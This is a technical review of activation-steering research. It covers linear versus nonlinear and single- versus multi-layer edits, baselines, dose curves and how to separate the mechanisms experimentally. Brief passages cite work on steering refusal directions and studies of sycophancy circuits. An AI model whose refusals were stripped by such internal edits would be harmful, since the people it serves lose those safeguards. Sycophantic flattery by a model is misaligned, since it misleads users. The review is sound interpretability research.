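*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares Linear-AcT with a new method in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on truthfulness, assigned topics, personality traits and emotions. The researchers tuned every method for each concept by cross-validation and used the same grid of doses for all of them. Their own method adds a single vector at one layer. To compute the vector, they take a difference in means and keep only the part in a subspace where the target concept varies more than other concepts do, which removes accidental differences in topic or writing style.

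These are the scores for Gemma, where topics have a maximum of 2 and the other scores a maximum of 100:

| Method | Truthfulness | Topics | Personality | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Rotation in a fixed plane | 82.1 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Filtered vector | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

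The filtered vector beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and domain. Linear-AcT was better than difference in means at steering personality in Llama and Qwen, but worse at steering emotions in all three models. Rotation had little effect on emotions, although Aparin and Gaintseva's work suggests that it should perform much like addition at a matched angle. A shared grid of doses may be poorly suited to rotation.

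Xenos and colleagues designed the winning method, which has two extra settings to tune. Even with both settings fixed in advance, it beat the other methods in three of the four domains in Gemma. In these tests, improving the direction helped more than replacing it with a more flexible affine map.

### Have these methods released a suppressed behaviour?

None of these experiments tested a nonlinear method on a verified case like Xun's, where a transplant shows that a site controls the behaviour but a linear direction at that site falls short. Most concerned tone, debate style, personality, emotion, sentiment or toxicity. Abdullaev and Pham included refusal, which can hide behaviour a model can produce. But linear directions already work on refusal in many models, so a better score from a nonlinear method would not show that linear edits are inadequate. In the recurrent networks, linear edits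 failed where a nonlinear one succeeded, but Csordás and colleagues were replacing remembered symbols, not releasing a suppressed ability.

The topics test of Xenos and colleagues comes closest to measuring release because it includes a condition in which the model is instructed to write about the topic. That instruction raised Gemma's score from 0.17 to 1.03, so the model could already do what the vectors were meant to elicit. If we treat the instructed score as full release, difference in means and Linear-AcT each achieved (0.48 − 0.17) / (1.03 − 0.17) = 0.36. The filtered vector, which is also a linear direction, achieved 0.78, closing most of the gap that difference in means had left in this test. These release rates are rough because the score combines the topic with fluency and relevance.

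## When must several sites be changed together?

Even a well-chosen edit at one site can fail if the rest of the model keeps suppressing the behaviour. Redundancy, compensation and dispersion can each cause this. To compare them, suppose a behaviour appears when its score, 2 − S, is above zero, where S is the total suppression. If S = 3, the score is −1 and the behaviour does not appear.

| | Source of the suppression | Score after removing one component | Score after removing more |
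|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two components each send a signal of 3, and S is the larger signal | −1 | 2, without both |
| Compensation | One component supplies 3, and a backup supplies 2.5 only if the first is missing | −0.5 | 2, without both |
| Dispersion | Ten components supply 0.3 each | −0.7 | 0.2, without four |

No single removal releases the behaviour, but adding 1.5 to the score after the signals have combined releases it in every row. Editing one site can therefore be enough if the signals have already combined there. This suits a behaviour such as an output format, where the same edit works for every prompt. If the right answer varies from prompt to prompt, a late edit would have to supply the answer itself, and the experimenter may need to stop the suppression earlier, at several sites.

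### Redundancy

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that removing components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. If two people throw stones at a bottle at the same moment, and either stone would break it, the bottle still breaks when one stone is taken away. Saturation can produce the same result in a neural network. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the input x of a third, whose output is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The output is 0.998 with both neurons, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. An experimenter who removes one neuron sees the output drop by less than 0.05 and may dismiss that neuron as unimportant.

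Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, where one component acts and stops another from acting. Backup attention heads, which take over when a main head is missing, are an example. An experimenter can find a backup by removing the main head and searching again. Overdetermination offers no obvious starting point, and testing every combination is impractical, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

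As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set by adding the most effective component at each step. In the redundancy example, this fails at the first step because removing either component alone doesn't change the score. Mueller also suggests switching components on as well as off, which works better in this example. In a run with no suppression, the score is 2, and adding either signal lowers it to −1, so two tests identify both components.

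Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of separate components often add up. Later evidence is only suggestive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, describes three attention heads as substitutes for one another, but they may be backups in Mueller's sense. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines heads that control which language a model writes in. Removing them raised perplexity for German, but hardly at all for French in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that heavy training on French gave these models redundant pathways, but the result would look the same if those heads did little for French.

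### Compensation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They tracked how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's original top-ranked token. When they replaced the output of a middle attention layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

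Some of this compensation came from another attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the top token's score and now lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the top token's score and a feed-forward layer responds by subtracting 2, for a net contribution of 1. Removing the 3 also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3, even though nothing has taken over the attention layer's role. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in the compensation, and nearly all of that compensation came from feed-forward layers. Compensation therefore doesn't prove that there is a backup to remove.

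Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several model families, on general text rather than selected facts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, the score rose above its original value.

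Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial share of self-repair, possibly 30%, to normalisation. Suppose the final activation is (4, 3), with length 5, and a token's score is the first entry divided by the length, or 0.8. A head that contributed (2, 0) accounts for 2/5 = 0.4 of that 0.8. Removing the head leaves (2, 3), with length 3.61 and a score of 0.55. The score falls by 0.25 instead of 0.4 because the remaining activation is divided by a smaller length.

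Both studies measured effects on tokens that the model favoured or should have favoured. Neither tested whether models compensate as strongly when an experimenter removes a component that suppresses a behaviour.

More recent work shows that layers also counteract one another in ordinary runs, with nothing removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer sometimes added part of it back, mostly early in the model.

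The reversal happens only along some directions. Patrawala and colleagues used a matrix to approximate a layer's response to small changes in its input. The response was about −1 times the change along some directions and about 0.5 times the change along others. Once the response is added, a change of size 2 would shrink to 0 where the multiplier is −1 and grow to 3 where it is 0.5.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these reversals could explain why steering sometimes needs very large doses, but they did not test any steering vectors. Reversals can't explain every case of resistance. The Phi family did not show them, yet Phi-4 was the model in which the sign direction of Agarwal and colleagues almost always failed. Reversals alone also don't require edits at several layers. If layer 11 cancels an edit made at layer 10, the experimenter can edit after layer 11 instead, or choose a direction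 that layer 11 does not cancel. Several edits may be needed if later layers keep recomputing the suppression, for example from unedited token positions.

### Dispersion

Some of the clearest evidence that a behaviour can be dispersed across several sites comes from models that process both images and text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies conflicts between what an image shows and what a model has learned to expect. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any one of the heads alone did not change the answer. Single removals still reduced the expected answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads made small separate contributions and were not fully redundant. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the need to change several sites varies between models.

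For sycophancy, *Gotta Catch them all* reports that the ten most influential heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the full layer's causal effect. Xun's search for a small set of components was inconclusive, which is also consistent with effects being spread across many components.

Detecting a signal in many layers is weaker evidence that those layers must be changed together. The residual stream can carry a signal forward from the layer that wrote it, so the probe that detected invented entities in Gemma from layer 5 onwards may have read the same signal at each layer.

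Even true dispersion may not require several edits, because one vector can offset many small contributions that add up in the residual stream. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the best layer for that vector depends on the concept, so testing the same layer for every concept can make single-vector steering look unreliable. Steering was more likely to work well at layers where the differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions, which an experimenter can measure before steering. If a multi-site edit beats a vector at one arbitrary layer, the vector may have been at the wrong layer.

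### Why edits at several layers do not simply add up

Adding the full difference at two layers can overshoot, as may have happened in Xun's model. Halving both additions fixes this if the activation stays unchanged between the two edits, but does not always fix it if a layer responds nonlinearly.

Suppose the activation after layer 1 is 1 in the suppressed run and 3 in the released run. Layer 2 adds max(0, x − 2) to its input x, so the suppressed activation stays at 1 and the released one becomes 3 + 1 = 4. The difference between the runs is 2 after layer 1 and 3 after layer 2. The experimenter wants a final value of 4.

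| Edit after layer 1 | Result | Output of layer 2 | Edit after layer 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 4 | None | 4 |
| None | 1 | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| +2 | 3 | 4 | +3 | 7 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 4 |

Each full edit works alone, but together they overshoot by 3. Halving both doses undershoots, because an activation of 2 is too small to produce the extra term in layer 2. In the last row, the experimenter measures the second difference after making the first edit. Layer 2 then outputs 2, so the remaining difference is 2 instead of 3.

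*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes such layer-by-layer recalculation as only a partial solution. This recalculation finalises each edit before fitting the next, so it cannot adjust an early edit to suit a later one. The paper's method, LinEAS, fits the edits at all layers together.

### Vectors at many layers

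The simplest multi-site edit adds the same vector at several layers, as Galeone and colleagues did in layers 20 to 25 of Gemma. In a model with a width of 4,096, the shared vector contains 4,096 numbers however many layers it is added to, while separate vectors for 32 layers contain 131,072 in total. Experimenters usually choose the layers by testing different ones.

Editing more layers can work better or worse than editing a few, as two individual cases in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) show. The paper compares editing all 32 layers with editing three chosen ones. In one case, editing every layer raised the target's probability from 0% to 1%, while editing three layers raised it to 91%. In the other, editing every layer raised it from 0% to 100%, while editing three layers raised it to only 53%.

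An experimenter may also use several layers to steer several behaviours at once. *SYNC* (2026) summarises earlier work in which applying each behaviour's vector at its own layer worked better than merging the vectors at one layer, because the behaviours interfered with each other less. This is a reason to apply different vectors at different layers, but it does not show that releasing any one behaviour requires changing more than one site.

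### Fitting all the edits together

Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS multiplies each entry of the activation by one number and adds another, which takes 8,192 numbers per layer at a width of 4,096. It is trained on two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences. Training adjusts the numbers at every layer so that the edited activations from the toxic sentences, taken as a collection, resemble the unedited ones from the non-toxic sentences. The objective is a sum over all layers, so training takes into account how each edit affects later layers.

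Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS on four models, using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for training. They measured the percentage of toxic responses and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%. These are the results for two of the models:

| Edit | Numbers fitted (Gemma) | Gemma2-2B, toxic | Gemma2-2B, exam | DeepSeek-7B, toxic | DeepSeek-7B, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
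| None | 0 | 4.0% | 53.0% | 4.3% | 48.3% |
| One vector at the middle layer | 2,300 | 4.9% | 51.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Separate vectors at all layers | 60,000 | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Linear-AcT, fitted without joint training | 120,000 | 1.6% | 52.4% | 2.2% | 47.7% |
| LinEAS, fitted jointly | 240,000 | 0.7% | 52.2% | 2.3% | 48.1% |

Adding a separate difference-in-means vector at every layer, each at a dose of 1, removed most toxic text but also reduced exam accuracy to about chance. In DeepSeek, perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, so the text was probably less toxic because it was incoherent. Using a dose of 1 at every layer risks the kind of overshoot seen in the two-layer example, and a lower dose might have worked better.

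Joint fitting with LinEAS left less than half as much toxicity in Gemma as Linear-AcT did, but made no clear difference in DeepSeek. The comparison is not fully matched, because each method used the type of layer where it performed best, and LinEAS had twice as many parameters in Gemma.

LinEAS can also select which sites to change. An optional penalty pushes each multiplier towards 1 and each added number towards 0, which leaves most entries unchanged. In Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the entries reduced toxicity roughly as much as editing all of them, and exam accuracy improved. When Rodríguez and colleagues used LinEAS to introduce five topics in Gemma, strong penalties repeatedly selected the same few layers.

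An experimenter should not judge jointly trained vectors one layer at a time. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that vectors trained together at all layers were nearly at right angles to vectors trained for a single layer. Jointly trained vectors can share the work of producing an effect that a single-layer vector has to produce alone.

### Low-rank edits at chosen positions

*ReFT* (2024) introduces a more flexible affine edit called LoReFT:

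h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The r rows of R are directions at right angles to one another. The edit replaces the activation's coordinates along those directions, Rh, with new values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose R selects the first of two coordinates, W selects the second and b is 1. Then (2, 3) becomes (4, 3), because the new first coordinate is 3 + 1. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this edit can make the change to one part of the activation depend on another part.

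An edit with r = 4 at a width of 4,096 has 32,772 numbers to fit, compared with almost 16.8 million for a full affine map. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a rank of 4 or more is often sufficient. The experimenter chooses the layers, how many tokens to edit at the beginning and end of the prompt, and whether those positions share the same edit. *ReFT* tuned these choices on data that did not overlap with its test data.

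In LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights. LoReFT did this although it trained far fewer parameters, equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. On four arithmetic tests, LoReFT scored lower than LoRA, at 42.6% against 46.9%. The researchers suggest that the edit's influence may fade over long answers.

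LoReFT did much worse with little data. When Rodríguez and colleagues trained it on their small set of sentences, DeepSeek's exam accuracy fell from 48.3% to 35.6%. A high score does not prove that the edit released an existing ability, because training on a task can create new causal pathways.

### Editing many sparse features

Circuit tracing is another way to choose sites. It can use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. The experimenter looks for features that affect the behaviour and traces how they influence one another. A circuit-level edit then strengthens or weakens many of these features in the same run. The edit can have as few as one adjustable number per feature, but training the autoencoders takes considerable computation.

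The rule for selecting features affects which sites an experimenter finds. Mueller describes a circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had kept only features that affected the output. Their circuit included a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but did not show how the model computed that feature. Mueller instead looked for features that affected the layer 3 feature's activation. The resulting circuit explained more of the computation, with features for individual numbers in the model's first layer, features for lists of numbers in the next layer, and features for increasing sequences in the one after that. Mueller did not use the circuit to release a suppressed behaviour.

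Because of the reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found, a feature extracted at one layer may represent information that the next layer removes, so strengthening the feature may have little effect. They suggest that methods that trace features across several layers could capture both the information and its removal.

### Several sites and nonlinear edits are separate choices

A multi-site edit can be affine at every site, and a nonlinear edit can act at just one.

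| | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | A difference-in-means vector at the middle layer | LinEAS or LoReFT |
| Nonlinear | K-Steering at one layer | LinEAS with a gate at each layer |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe the gated version of LinEAS, which trains the gates and the affine maps together. The training also needs a penalty for changing neutral text, because without it the gates end up close to 1 for every token and the method becomes ordinary LinEAS.

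An affine edit can have a nonlinear effect on later activations because the layers after it are nonlinear. In the two-layer example, adding 1 after layer 1 makes the extra term in layer 2 appear once the original activation exceeds 1, instead of 2. No affine edit after layer 2 can reproduce that change for every input. Success with affine edits at several layers is therefore not evidence that any site needs a nonlinear edit. If an experiment compares a nonlinear edit at many layers with a vector at one layer, both the type of edit and the number of layers change, so we cannot tell which mattered.

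### Does Xun's model need edits at several layers?

Changing a single layer can be enough. On the reversed worlds in Xun's first experiment, a transplant in any one layer except the last restored most of the behaviour, so any redundant or backup signals elsewhere were too weak to prevent release. Each transplant still changed several sites, because it covered many token positions. Changing several layers may be necessary on the CLadder worlds, where the vectors were not enough and Xun reports no transplant.

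## What evidence would separate these mechanisms from a better linear direction?

A nonlinear edit at several sites may outperform a vector at one site because of its extra flexibility, or because the vector was a poor one. An experimenter can tell these apart by adding nonlinearity and extra sites one at a time and checking whether each addition helps on prompts not used to fit the edit.

### Adding one freedom at a time

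| Step | Edit | What it adds | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fixed vector for every prompt and position | Nothing yet | Random vectors |
| 2 | A per-instance vector, the same at every position | The change can vary by prompt | Step 1 |
| 3 | A separate vector for each position | The change can vary by position | Step 2, or step 1 if the vectors are the same for every prompt |
| 4 | A low-rank affine edit | The change can depend on the activation, along a few directions | Fixed vectors from steps 1 and 3 |
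| 5 | A full affine map | The same, along every direction | Step 4 |
| 6 | Affine maps at several sites | More places to intervene | Step 5 |
| 7 | A nonlinear map at one site | The change can depend on the activation in more complicated ways | Step 5 |
| 8 | Nonlinear maps at several sites | Both of the last two freedoms | Steps 6 and 7 |

A more flexible edit can usually reproduce the simpler one, so with good training it should fit the training prompts at least as well. A higher score on those prompts is no evidence for the more complex mechanism. The flexible edit has to score higher on held-out prompts, with both edits given the same data, training objective and tuning effort. Step 8 has to beat both step 6 and step 7, because otherwise one of its two kinds of flexibility is unnecessary.

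Steps 2 and 3 are a partial exception to this order, because per-instance vectors usually require a second run in which the behaviour appears. These steps help establish what change is needed to release the behaviour, and the later steps test whether an edit can predict that change from the suppressed activation alone.

If replacing the whole activation at a site works no better than a linear edit, a nonlinear edit there has little to improve. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports such a case. The researchers trained Qwen to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations at one token, left the visible text unchanged, and checked whether the model's next state followed from the new value. A linear edit restricted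 to 16 directions worked in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random sets of 16 directions. One or two directions were enough for the full effect, and replacing the whole activation did no better.

These comparisons need the same test at every step. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, can score neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder features and nonlinear features the same way. Researchers edit the features and check how closely the model's output matches the prediction of an explicit causal model.

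### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap closed

A score means little without knowing what a meaningless edit would achieve and how much the site can achieve at all. Control edits, such as random vectors of the same length, supply the floor. A transplant at the same site, on the same prompts, supplies the ceiling. The share of the gap closed is then

G = (y_edit − y_floor) / (y_ceiling − y_floor),

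where y is the average score for the behaviour. If random vectors produce the behaviour in 20% of cases, the edit in 50% and the transplant in 80%, then G = 30/60 = 0.5. The release rate sets zero at the unedited model instead, so it gives an edit credit for effects that any disturbance of the same size would produce.

An edit's measured effectiveness also depends on the ceiling used. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures effectiveness as the share of the distance to a perfect score that an edit closes. By that measure, an edit that raises a score from 40% to 60% closes a third of the distance. But if a transplant at the same site reaches only 70%, the edit has achieved two-thirds of the improvement known to be possible there.

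Several controls can serve as the baseline for judging an edit's effect. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) lists random directions, noise of matched size and shuffled positions among the controls used in earlier work. For an edit that needs training, a stricter control is the same edit trained on shuffled labels.

The verb-tense experiment in Qwen shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The steering vector achieved 0.54 of the reference effect, and a random direction achieved 0.18. With the random direction as the baseline, the vector closed about 0.45 of the gap to the reference effect. But three other directions derived from task activations achieved 0.61 to 0.67, so with any of them as the baseline, the vector closed none of the gap. Xun's ungated test had no random-vector control, so it is unclear how much the intercept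 would have fallen with a random vector of the same length.

The transplant is not a true upper bound on an edit's effect. In the same Qwen experiment, a transplant at one layer achieved only 0.014 of the reference effect, far less than the vector. Dividing the vector's effect by that transplant's effect would give a "share" of about 39. The researchers used a transplant at the chosen layer and every later one as their reference, and they note that an edit can still exceed it.

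Averaging the shares from individual prompts can also distort the result. Suppose a transplant raises the score by 10 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while an edit raises it by 5 and 0.2. The edit's shares of the transplant's gain are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Dividing the edit's total gain by the transplant's total gain gives 5.2/10.1, or about 0.51, and is less sensitive to prompts where there was almost nothing to release. Xun averaged the individual rates, after excluding worlds with very small differences.

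### Matched linear controls

A matched linear control has the same data, sites, objective and tuning effort as the nonlinear edit. If the nonlinear edit performs better, none of these can explain the difference. But the comparison is informative only if the control performs about as well as a linear edit can.

Suppose a nonlinear edit closes 0.60 of the gap, its matched control closes 0.05, and a difference-in-means vector at the same site closes 0.55. Nonlinearity appears to add 0.55 when measured against the control, but it adds only 0.05 over the vector. If the control was a full affine map, it could have copied the vector exactly, so its low score means that training failed to find a good linear edit.

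*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports that, in a study of refusal, a linear version of an invertible map did far worse than the nonlinear version after the same training, although ordinary linear methods did well. This could happen for two reasons. The training procedure may be bad at finding linear edits, in which case the linear control is weak evidence about whether a linear edit would suffice. Or the ordinary methods may have had an advantage that the control lacked, such as more sites, in which case the control is informative about one site but not about linear interventions in general.

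An experimenter can guard against a weak control by training it from the best known vector and again from several random starting points. If the control still scores below a simpler edit that it could reproduce, it needs more work before anyone uses it as evidence.

Any kind of edit can underperform if its target is poorly chosen. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a steering benchmark in which researchers chose sparse autoencoder features by automatic labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with supervised selection, steering with the features performed nearly as well as LoRA, the benchmark's weight-training reference.

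Both edits should also use the same layer, or have their layers tuned equally. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the best layer in Gemma-2-2B by steering at all 26. The researchers then tried to predict it with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, but this worked well only for geography. If a shortcut like this is used to choose the linear control's layer, the control may fail because it was applied at the wrong layer.

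*SwordBench* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear methods fairly, though for detecting concepts in images, not steering. Nonlinear classifiers won slightly more often than two well-fitted linear ones, but neither linear method differed significantly from them in a paired test across concepts. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. A third linear method, based on sparse autoencoders, lost much more often, so using it as the only control would have exaggerated the value of nonlinearity.

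The nonlinear edit can also be too flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) warns that unrestricted nonlinear maps are highly expressive, and describes a simpler, less expressive nonlinear projection. Starting with a restricted map splits step 7 into smaller steps, which makes it easier to see how much nonlinearity helps.

### Do two sites act jointly?

Testing whether two sites work together requires four conditions: no edit, an edit at site A, an edit at site B, and both edits. Suppose the behaviour appears in 2% of responses with no edit, 12% with either edit alone and 48% with both. Each edit alone adds 10 percentage points, but together they add 46, which looks like strong synergy.

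Percentage points are a poor scale for this because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, have no such limits.

| Edits | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | −3.89 |
| A only | 12% | −1.99 |
| B only | 12% | −1.99 |
| Both | 48% | −0.08 |

Each edit alone adds 1.90 to the log-odds. If the effects add up, both edits together should give log-odds of −3.89 + 1.90 + 1.90 = −0.09, or a success rate of 47.7%, which is almost exactly the observed rate. On a third scale, each edit multiplies the success rate by 6, so independent effects would give 2% × 6 × 6 = 72%. The same four success rates therefore show synergy in percentage points, no interaction in log-odds, and interference in ratios.

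Log-odds are a natural scale when a model chooses between two tokens. Under softmax, the log-odds equal the difference between the two tokens' scores, which the final matrix computes from a sum of contributions in the residual stream. If two edits each add to this difference without affecting each other, their effects are additive in log-odds but can still look synergistic in percentage points. Researchers who claim synergy should therefore state which scale they are using, ideally before collecting data, and report the scores as well as the success rates.

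Even in log-odds, averaging over prompts can hide an interaction between sites. Suppose half of the prompts never show the behaviour, and the other half show it in 4% of cases with no edit, 24% with either edit and 96% with both. The overall rates are again 2%, 12% and 48%, which fit additive effects. But in the half that responds, additive effects predict only 71% with both edits, not 96%, so the sites interact strongly on these prompts.

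Low success rates also make the estimate imprecise. With 100 separate prompts in each condition, a rate of 2% means two successes. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction in this example runs from about −1.7 to 1.7 in log-odds, so the experiment could miss a fivefold difference in the odds.

If two edits each leave the score unchanged alone but raise it together, no order-preserving change of scale can make their effects additive. Redundancy produces this pattern. The experimenter must measure a continuous score to establish it, because each edit alone may bring the model closer to the behaviour while leaving the success rate at 0%.

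An interaction still doesn't show that several sites are necessary, because both edits together are a larger intervention than either alone. If edit A's effect in log-odds is proportional to its dose, doubling that dose also gives 47.7% without editing site B. A test should therefore compare the pair with the best single-site edit, after tuning both.

A single edit may also rely on several components to carry its effect. In the state-tracking experiment, an edit at one token and one layer worked in both versions of the task. In the first version, cutting one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the second, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting a set of four connections removed about 69%.

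### What a dose curve can show

A linear feature can produce a curved response because of normalisation or because scores are converted to probabilities. For example, if the log-odds of a behaviour are exactly 2m − 4, where m is the dose, the probability of the behaviour follows a curve as m increases.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
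| Probability | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

An experimenter who stops at a dose of 1 sees little change and may think the vector is too weak. The probability rises sharply between 1 and 3, which looks like a threshold, and plateaus after 4, even though the feature stays the same throughout.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a model of this kind. They asked language models whether they would make various statements, including some typical of a persona that believes life has no meaning. The models rarely gave the persona's answers by default but did so after enough examples in the prompt, so this was suppressed behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, N, and the dose of a difference-in-means vector, then fitted

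log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting tendency, a is the strength of steering, γ is the strength of examples, and α reduces the effect of additional examples. Within a limited range of doses, the response was S-shaped. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for doses left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Qwen and Gemma gave similar results.

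Their formula also adds the effects of steering and examples in log-odds. With a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 2% without steering or examples. A steering dose of 1 or four examples alone raises it to 12%, and the two together raise it to 50%. These rates are nearly the same as in the two-site example, but here the prompt replaces one of the sites.

Linear effects can also produce a reversal. Suppose that at dose m the target token has a score of m, a rival has 2m − 6 and the default token has 2, so all three scores are linear in the dose. The target's probability is 12% at a dose of 0, 79% at 4 and 12% again at 8, because the rival overtakes it. Bigelow and colleagues saw a different kind of reversal at very large doses, where the models' answers fell back to chance. They suggest that the linear description holds only within part of activation space.

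An S-shaped curve on its own would continue towards 100%, so a plateau well below full release needs a further explanation, which normalisation can provide. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), the second coordinate of the normalised activation never exceeds 0.8, whatever the dose. If a behaviour requires 0.9, this vector cannot release it, but the vector (0, 1) can, because a large enough dose brings that coordinate as close to 1 as necessary. Even a real plateau in Xun's model would therefore not have ruled out a better linear direction.

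Many nonlinear mechanisms could also produce an S-shaped curve, so the curve doesn't prove that a feature is linear. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, but their theory makes the stricter prediction that the same dose should shift the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. Testing this on individual prompts would be more informative than adding doses to an average curve.

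A flat curve is consistent with the most explanations. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model might represent the persona nonlinearly, the steering vector might be poor, or the model might not represent the persona at all.

### New inputs, side effects and the size of the edit

Held-out prompts are a weak test of transfer if they closely resemble the training prompts. As Braun describes, some researchers compute steering vectors from free-form text and others from multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score. An experimenter could fit a linear and a nonlinear edit on multiple-choice questions and compare them on free-form text. If the nonlinear edit loses its advantage there, it probably fitted something about the question format. If it keeps its advantage, this is stronger evidence for nonlinearity than outperforming the linear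 edit on more multiple-choice questions.

Comparisons should also account for side effects, since an edit can often release more of a behaviour by disturbing the model more. In the steering benchmark described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, language-model judges score each response from 0 to 2 for the target concept, fluency and following the instruction. The benchmark combines these scores with a harmonic mean, so a response that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 rather than the ordinary average of 1.33. Because the best dose may differ between methods, the benchmark selects the dose with the highest combined score separately for each method and concept. For every method, a higher dose made the model worse at following instructions.

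Siu and colleagues used five linear methods to steer behaviours such as bias and hallucination in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then measured the side effects on other behaviours. Scores on reasoning and factual tests usually changed little, while sycophancy and the tendency to claim human traits changed more. An experiment that measures only accuracy on such tests can therefore underestimate an edit's side effects.

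They also tested a gate, which controls when the edit applies. It often reduced side effects considerably with only a small loss of effectiveness. Gating makes the edit nonlinear, but this kind of advantage is evidence for intervening selectively, not for releasing the behaviour through a nonlinear mechanism. To test for such a mechanism, the experimenter should give the linear and nonlinear edits the same gate and compare them at doses that cause equal side effects.

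An edit's size is harder to interpret. A small edit that releases a behaviour may be closer to what the model does naturally, especially if its length is similar to the size of the difference between suppressed and released runs. But which of two edits is smaller can depend on how we measure size. An edit of length 2 at each of 100 positions has a total length of 200. An edit of length 10 at one position has a twentieth of that total, but is five times longer where it acts. A short edit can also have a large effect if later layers amplify its direction. Neither total nor local length is strong evidence about whether the edit needed to be nonlinear.

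### Vectors that look different

Two vectors can point in very different directions and still have the same effect. Suppose later layers use only 2x + y from an activation (x, y). Adding (1, 0) raises 2x + y by 2, and so does adding (0, 2), although the vectors are at right angles. In general, adding a component that later layers ignore changes a vector's direction without changing its effect.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in practice for five traits in two models. The researchers altered vectors in orthogonal directions, extracted them by other methods and varied the prompts, but could not tell the resulting directions apart by the models' behaviour. The vectors still worked, but their success did not show that their directions represent the traits. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *There Is More to Refusal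 in Large Language Models* that geometrically distinct refusal directions steer models in much the same way.

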